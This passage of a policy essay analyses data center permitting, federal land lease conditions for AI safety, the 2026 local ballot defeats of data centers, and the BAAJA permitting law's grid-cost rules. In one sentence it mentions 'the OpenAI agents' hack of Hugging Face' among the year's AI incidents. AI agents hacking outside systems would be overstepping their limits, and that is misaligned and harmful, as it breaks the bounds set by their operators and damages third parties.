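The plan does not define "AI-friendly," so a state could not know beforehand whether it would lose its priority by passing a disclosure law, much as developers in June 2026 could not look up the standard for releasing a model. The plan would also put permitting and AI safety regulation in conflict by design, because a state that adopted safety rules would get slower permits.

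### What the fast route has to be worth

A developer will accept conditions only if the fast route is worth more than its best alternative. Suppose the route saves *m* months, each month is worth *v* to the company, and the conditions cost *c*. The company accepts if

*mv* > *c*.

To use invented numbers, if building on a federal site saves a company 12 months and each month is worth $200 million, the time saved is worth $2.4 billion. After spending $0.5 billion on security measures and $1.5 billion on clean power, the company would be $0.4 billion better off. But if it could build in another state only six months later than on the federal site, the time saved would be worth $1.2 billion, less than the $2 billion cost of the conditions. The company would turn the offer down, and the government would get neither the security nor the clean power.

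Texas is a realistic alternative. Chilson and Smith report that its grid added 25 gigawatts of capacity from 2021 to 2023, compared with 15 gigawatts for the next fastest grid. IFP worries about the Persian Gulf states, which offer cheap energy and large investment funds.

Developers would probably find conditions that delay a project harder to accept than conditions that raise its costs. IFP estimates that a data center using Nvidia's H100 chips costs about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, with electricity adding about 5%. If the price of electricity doubled for all four years, the extra cost would be about $2,250 per chip, the same as leaving the equipment idle for 2.4 months. A developer could therefore pay for expensive clean power much more easily than it could wait for a new kind of reactor. Gas plants can also involve a wait, and a quick permit is worth little to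 a company that cannot get a turbine. IFP cites a report that the largest turbine maker had sold out beyond 2030.

Federal land becomes more valuable when local governments refuse projects. The Society of Environmental Journalists' July 2026 news summary, *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers*, reports that officials hope to use federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition. That opposition therefore puts the government in a stronger position to ask for AI safety duties, although Trump has not publicly used it that way.

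Even at Portsmouth, it is unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings will be on federal land. Forster reports that SB Energy's applications for stream and wetland permits describe data centers on a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby. Lease terms like Biden's would cover the models on the leased site, but might not cover a model trained on that private land.

### The problem of too many conditions

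The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for semiconductor factories. The Commerce Department wanted applicants to describe plans for workers' child care, for suppliers owned by women and minorities, and for the climate, among other things. Ezra Klein, who later co-wrote *Abundance*, criticized these conditions in a 2023 New York Times column. He accepted that the goals were good but thought that pursuing all of them at once, a habit he called "everything-bagel liberalism", could defeat the main one, which was to make chips in America at a competitive cost.

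The largest chipmakers applied despite the conditions, and by January 2025 the department had signed awards for most of the money. Subsidies to a single company could reach billions of dollars, enough to outweigh a good deal of paperwork. The program still had a permitting problem, because federal money could make a factory subject to NEPA. In October 2024, Congress exempted many of the projects from it.

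Biden's order carried a greater risk because it had ten lease terms and 16 selection criteria but offered no subsidy to offset them. In the invented example, the company still gained $0.4 billion after meeting the security and clean power conditions. If American chips, spare computing for startups and labor standards cost another $0.2 billion each, the company would lose $0.2 billion by accepting. It could afford any one of these additions, but with all three it would probably decline, and the government would lose the security it originally wanted.

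Adding goals to a program can also win it supporters. Labor standards give unions a reason to defend it, and clean power requirements do the same for environmental groups. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes binding renewable energy requirements and full participation in state utility planning, though no federal lease is known to include these conditions.

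But conditions may not last after their supporters leave office. The White House justified revoking Biden's order by attacking its climate and diversity requirements, but the revocation also ended its security terms. A separate order on security might have lasted longer, since Trump's officials are also concerned about Chinese hackers. IFP cites the CHIPS Act as a precedent for such a narrow condition. Companies that took the subsidies had to limit expansion in China and show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and the government could take money back if they broke the terms. Those conditions protected what the government was paying for, which is harder to say of the CHIPS program's child care requirements.

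Broad permitting reform gives developers less reason to make promises about AI safety in exchange for faster permits, because they can build quickly without making such promises. The December 2026 law, for example, limited NEPA lawsuits for every project. Such reform does not weaken a safety law that applies to every developer.

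## Data center opposition and the 2026 permitting law

Presidents can offer developers federal land and quicker federal approvals, but a data center on private land needs approval mostly from towns, counties and states, many of which have begun to refuse. This backlash has changed laws, elections and the fate of projects. Supporters of AI safety rules had warned of a backlash for years, but they expected it to follow an accident caused by an AI model rather than the construction of data centers.

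### Moratoria and ballot measures

A moratorium is a temporary ban on new projects, usually giving officials time to write rules. Early in 2026, The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* listed data center moratoriums in Prince George's County, Maryland, in St. Charles, Missouri, and in several counties in Indiana and around Atlanta. It also reported that communities were blocking or delaying projects worth tens of billions of dollars. New York's governor has paused the largest projects statewide. In Maine, eight more towns adopted bans by wide margins, according to The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*.

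The largest test came with the midterm elections on November 3, 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centers (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). Other counts differ a little. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives 45 measures, and Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) had 33 restrictions passed or leading late on election night.

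Ohio had 21 of the 41 data center measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory.

The near sweep of local ballots overstates national opposition to data centers, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. Polls also show widespread opposition, though it is less lopsided. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year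 earlier.

People are less opposed to data centers that aren't near them. A Politico and Public First poll, which The New Republic cited in early 2026, found that 37% supported data centers, 28% opposed them, and 28% were neutral. But support for banning their construction was already growing. In Morning Consult's polling, it trailed opposition to a ban by two points in October 2025 and led by five in November.

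### What opponents object to

Campaign messages help show what motivates voters, because candidates tend to repeat whatever wins votes. In 2025, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, their first wins for the commission in decades, after campaigning on rising energy prices that they blamed on data centers. The commission regulates electricity rates and has no authority over AI models, so a voter who mainly feared AI had little reason to care who won.

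In Texas, Democrats ran against public money for data centers. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for them, which is projected to cost $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) calls Ohio the epicenter of the movement against data centers. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

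Mahoney describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years before data centers became a national issue. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concerns about land use, local control and the economic impact of AI.

| Concern | Where it came up | Who can address it |
|---|---|---|
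| Electricity bills | Georgia commission races, Ohio and Texas campaigns | State utility commissions, federal energy regulators |
| Air pollution | Memphis, Tennessee | State and local air agencies |
| Water, noise, loss of farmland | Local measures in Ohio and Illinois, a Michigan farmland project | Zoning boards, state water agencies |
| Tax breaks | Texas races | State legislatures, counties |
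| AI's effect on jobs and the economy | Coverage of the ballot measures | Congress and the states, though frontier AI laws barely touch it |
| Dangerous AI models | National polls about AI more than local campaigns | AI safety laws |

The wording of the Ohio bans also suggests that the buildings were the main problem, since a 25-megawatt limit ignores what the computers do.

Fear of AI probably still contributed. Opposition to data centers near people's homes rose by 29 points in a year that included the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face and the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5. The same year also brought more projects and higher electricity prices, so it is unclear from the increase alone which mattered more. The Georgia wins came months before either AI incident, which suggests that the movement didn't need them to start. A survey could separate the motives by asking opponents whether they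 would accept a nearby data center if it paid for its own power, or if the law required safety tests of the models inside. Most published polls ask only whether respondents would accept one.

### Would AI safety rules have prevented this?

Safety rules could have done little about most of the complaints. In the break-even formula for delay and backlash, *p* and *q* are the chances of a stoppage without and with the rule. Opposition over bills and water raises both by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Supporters of safety rules therefore can't count the 2026 ballot measures as a disaster that their rules would have prevented. They can count only the opposition that comes from fear of the models, which nobody has measured.

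New York passed the RAISE Act and still paused large data centers. This is weak evidence about whether AI safety laws reduce opposition to data centers, because the act had not taken effect by then, but it at least shows that passing such a law doesn't end that opposition.

The influence may run the other way, from data centers to AI rules. The New Republic urges Democrats to campaign on skepticism of AI in general. Senator Edward Markey responded to the election results by saying that tech chief executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A legislator who won office by attacking data centers could easily support AI safety bills too. Those bills might be good, but they would not fix what voters complained about. Similarly, the thalidomide disaster was about drug safety, but it helped pass a law mostly about whether drugs worked.

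Openness might have helped more. The New Republic reports that Elon Musk's company xAI began running a data center in Memphis without going through the permitting process, possibly illegally, and added pollution to a community that already had bad air. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some City Council members knew nothing about the project.

### Are these the procedures that reformers want to cut?

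Much of The New Republic's article attacks the abundance movement's ties to the AI industry. For example, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe supplied half of a $120 million fund for abundance causes, and a trade group funded by Amazon, Google and OpenAI helped sponsor the movement's 2025 conference. These ties are a reason to check the movement's claims carefully, but they don't make the claims wrong. The article accepts that abundance thinking doesn't require enthusiasm for AI.

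The article's stronger argument is about procedure. Abundance writers complain that community meetings, air quality standards and public interest lawsuits let small groups block useful projects, but communities now use these tools to fight data centers. The article implies that weakening these tools to help apartment buildings and power lines would also weaken them against data centers. Large companies are also building data centers quickly, often over their neighbors' objections, which seems to contradict the movement's premise that America can't build.

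One reply is that a community's power to refuse a project differs from an opponent's power to delay it. When Piqua voted on data centers, every voter could take part and the town had an answer in one night. By suing over a gap in an environmental study, a single group can hold up a project for years after elected officials have approved it. Congress can limit such lawsuits without restricting local votes. Frazier's complaint that hearings attract unrepresentative crowds doesn't apply to a ballot measure, although a local vote still leaves out people elsewhere who would benefit, as happens when towns block housing. That omission matters less for data centers than for housing, because a company can often put its computers in another county, while people need homes near their work.

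Memphis needed enforcement of its existing rules, so the case doesn't specifically support lengthy studies. Most permitting reform plans, including Liscow's, would keep limits on a site's emissions.

*BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), from the climate group Evergreen Action, argues that slow permitting makes data centers dirtier. A gas pipeline needs one main federal approval, while a long power line needs the consent of every state it crosses. Companies that can't get power from the grid build their own gas plants, and have proposed about 90 gigawatts of them. Evergreen says that a transmission line can take up to 17 years to permit and a pipeline less than three. The 17-year figure is a worst case, so the typical gap is smaller. Still, the shortage of lines is real. Evergreen estimates that the country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage line a year but built only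 about 300 in 2024.

The New Republic acknowledges that different rules apply to housing, power lines and data centers, which leaves room to reform some and keep others. But its political warning proved accurate. Within hours of the main federal permitting bill's release in September, opponents were planning to tie it to data centers, according to a transcript that Heatmap News cites.

### What the new law changes

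Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on September 30, 2026. President Trump signed it on December 3. The nearly 500-page law covers power plants, pipelines, transmission lines, public transit and other projects.

The law narrows environmental reviews in several ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a summary of the bill as introduced. It removes more kinds of federal decisions from NEPA. An agency may combine categorical exclusions, the exemptions for routine projects, to cover one project, and may skip its own review if a state or tribal review does the same job. Other agencies must accept the lead agency's choice of how detailed a study to write. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) describes and supports new exemptions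 for replacing the wires on existing power lines and for upgrading existing gas pipelines.

The law also sets new deadlines for federal reviews (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*). Agencies must fit endangered species consultations into the environmental review's timetable. States must decide within nine months whether certain gas and transmission projects meet water quality rules.

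Besides the 150-day limit on NEPA suits, the law changes who can sue and what a judge can do. The table is based on Joule Post's account.

| Subject | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue over a review | Anyone who claimed an injury | People directly harmed who raised the issue during the comment period |
| Where they sue | Often the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | The circuit where the project is |
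| Early order to stop work | Possible over a likely NEPA violation | Not over a NEPA violation alone |
| Flawed review | A judge could cancel the approval | The agency corrects the review while work continues |
| State refusal to certify water quality | Broad grounds | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Nationwide Clean Water Act permits | Last five years | Last 10 years |

If the Army Corps of Engineers approved Amazon's wetland permit at New Carlisle after a careless environmental review, opponents would have 150 days to sue. If they won on NEPA grounds alone, the Corps would have to improve its study, but Amazon could keep building in the meantime and might fill the wetland before the study was finished. Opponents could still ask a judge to stop the work for violating another law, such as the Clean Water Act.

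Congress thus went further than the intermediate rules IFP had set out, under which judges could still cancel approvals in exceptional cases. The "Alligator Alcatraz" detention center raised the worry that agencies will skip or rush a study if they can keep building anyway, and that worry now applies more widely. Abigail Dillen, president of Earthjustice Action, named immigration detention centers among the projects the law would speed up.

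How much time the limits on lawsuits will save is uncertain. Joule Post writes that projects took 53 months to start operating if they faced lawsuits and 38 if they didn't, but it seems to have swapped the two figures from the Resources for the Future study it cites. Shorter deadlines and narrower reviews may well save more time than these limits.

The government will also find it harder to withdraw a final permit, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). This helps investors who fear the next administration will dislike their project, whether a wind farm or a pipeline. It will also protect a bad approval from a later administration that wants to correct it.

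The law's transmission section has the widest support. *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, 2026) describes new federal power to overcome obstacles to lines between regions, and rules for sharing the cost of those lines. Regional grid operators must also coordinate their planning. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reports that even environmental groups that fought the law consider its transmission reforms vital to climate goals.

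### Making data centers pay for the grid

The law directs federal regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Utilities must separately report the electricity they sell to data centers, and states can use the money to lower other customers' rates.

A hypothetical example shows why the method of sharing grid costs matters. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year and its customers use 900 megawatts. A new 100-megawatt data center then requires upgrades that cost another $30 million a year. If everyone pays the same price per megawatt, the data center pays $13 million and the other customers pay $117 million, which is $17 million more than before. If the data center must instead pay its share of the old grid plus the whole upgrade, it pays $40 million and the other customers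 pay $90 million, which is $10 million less than before.

Under the second method, the other customers still owe for the upgrade if the data center closes after five years. Evergreen says the law protects households from paying for data centers that shut down or never open.

*Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman et al., 2026), a paper from the consulting firm Grid Strategies, estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers, $35 billion more than under current policy. Senator Martin Heinrich's office, which cited the estimate, said this would happen over ten years. Divided among roughly 130 million American households over that period, the extra $35 billion would come to about $27 a year each. Households would save less than that, because businesses also pay for transmission. The saving would be much larger in places with many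 data centers, where most of the opposition is.

The estimate probably comes from a friendly source. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the paper, also funds abundance groups, according to The New Republic. John Arnold, who founded the philanthropy, sits on the board of Meta, which builds data centers and would have to pay.

Officials describe the duty differently. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a sponsor, says data centers must pay for the grid upgrades their consumption requires. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says developers must also develop the power supply for their data centers and provide the money up front. Whitehouse's version would let a company buy power from existing plants, which could still raise prices for everyone when supplies are short.

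### Who voted for it, and why

The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19, with 15 Democrats in favor and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, against. The House approved it 249 to 176 on December 1. Most House Democrats voted no, and only 46 voted yes (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*).

The bill needed those Democrats' votes to pass. If all 46 had voted no, it would have lost in the House by 222 to 203. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so based on the final vote, the sponsors could have lost only two of the 15.

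Clean energy companies and environmental groups, usually allies, split over the bill. The American Clean Power Association and Advanced Energy United supported it because wind and solar farms depend on new transmission lines to carry their power to cities. Oil and gas companies, labor unions and the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, also supported it. The Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and Earthjustice opposed it because it limits lawsuits, weakens water and wildlife rules, and helps pipelines. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who wants permitting reform, voted no because of changes to historic preservation law that tribes opposed.

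Oil Change International, an environmental group, called the bill a "massive giveaway" to the data center industry, while some supporters claimed it wouldn't help data centers at all. Blum rejects both descriptions in Heatmap News, writing that lack of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI data centers, so a law that speeds up power plants and lines must help them. The law also makes data centers pay more for what they use.

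The consumer protections probably won some Democratic votes. Many winning Democrats had just campaigned on making data centers pay for their power, and the provision gave them an answer to voters who asked why they had helped the industry. Evergreen based much of its support on these protections. They did not persuade most House Democrats, however. Few of those members can have objected to lower bills, but they cared more about the environmental harm and about bargaining from a stronger position. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reported that Senators Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden wanted to wait for the next Congress, when Democrats will have more power.

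Other parts of the bill also attracted Democrats, so the effect of the consumer protections is hard to isolate. Representative Josh Harder of California told DiGangi that the cost-sharing rules for transmission were by far the most important part. The sponsors had also put the protections in the bill before the November 3 election, in response to a year of local fights and rising electricity bills. The election results made those protections more valuable.

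The election may also have affected the timing of the vote. Blum reports that people following the bill thought any version would be less likely to pass once Democrats controlled the House. The backlash may therefore have sped up the law's passage as well as shaped its contents.

### No AI safety rule

The Congressional Research Service lists seven titles in the bill as introduced, covering environmental review, clean water, endangered species, protection of approved permits, transmission, energy permitting and historic preservation. None concerns the testing, security or release of AI models. There was little chance to add rules on these subjects later, because the Senate passed the bill without amendments from rank-and-file members and the House accepted the Senate's text unchanged.

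Congress offered faster permits in exchange for grid payments, whereas Biden had tried to use access to federal land to secure safety tests. Voters could see how a data center affected their electricity bills, and the bill's sponsors could put a dollar figure on the benefit. Safety conditions are harder to justify in those terms. The duty to pay also applies to every large data center, while a company could have avoided the terms of a federal lease by building elsewhere.

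### What the law leaves to others

Federal agencies have until June 1, 2027, 180 days after the signing, to rewrite their environmental review procedures. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has much of the remaining work. McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the commission's main problem is deciding which of its new tasks to do first.

The timing matters to households because the limits on lawsuits took effect when Trump signed the law, but the consumer protections need the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to act, and its record on the subject is mixed. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states complained in July that the commission's June order on large customers left open who pays for grid upgrades in the mid-Atlantic region. Until FERC settles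 this, opponents have given up some of their power to sue in return for a protection they don't yet have. Liscow's bargain over environmental review has a similar weakness, though the new law includes a section on hiring and keeping permitting staff, which may help if later budgets support it.

The law also can't shorten the studies that grid operators do before they connect a new power plant. At the end of 2024, about 2,290 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting for a connection, nearly twice the combined capacity of all American power plants. In the mid-Atlantic region, the wait had grown to more than eight years. New transmission lines should eventually shorten the queue, but they take years to build.

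The law does not change local zoning powers. It creates a Data Center Community Assistance Program, which gives local governments technical advice on proposals, but they can still reject a project. Piqua's ban remains in force, and an Indiana county's vote to keep its farmland would also stand. Developers who lose a local vote can still look to federal land. Oregon's senators proposed an amendment to ban data centers there, but the Republican majority did not let the Senate vote on it.
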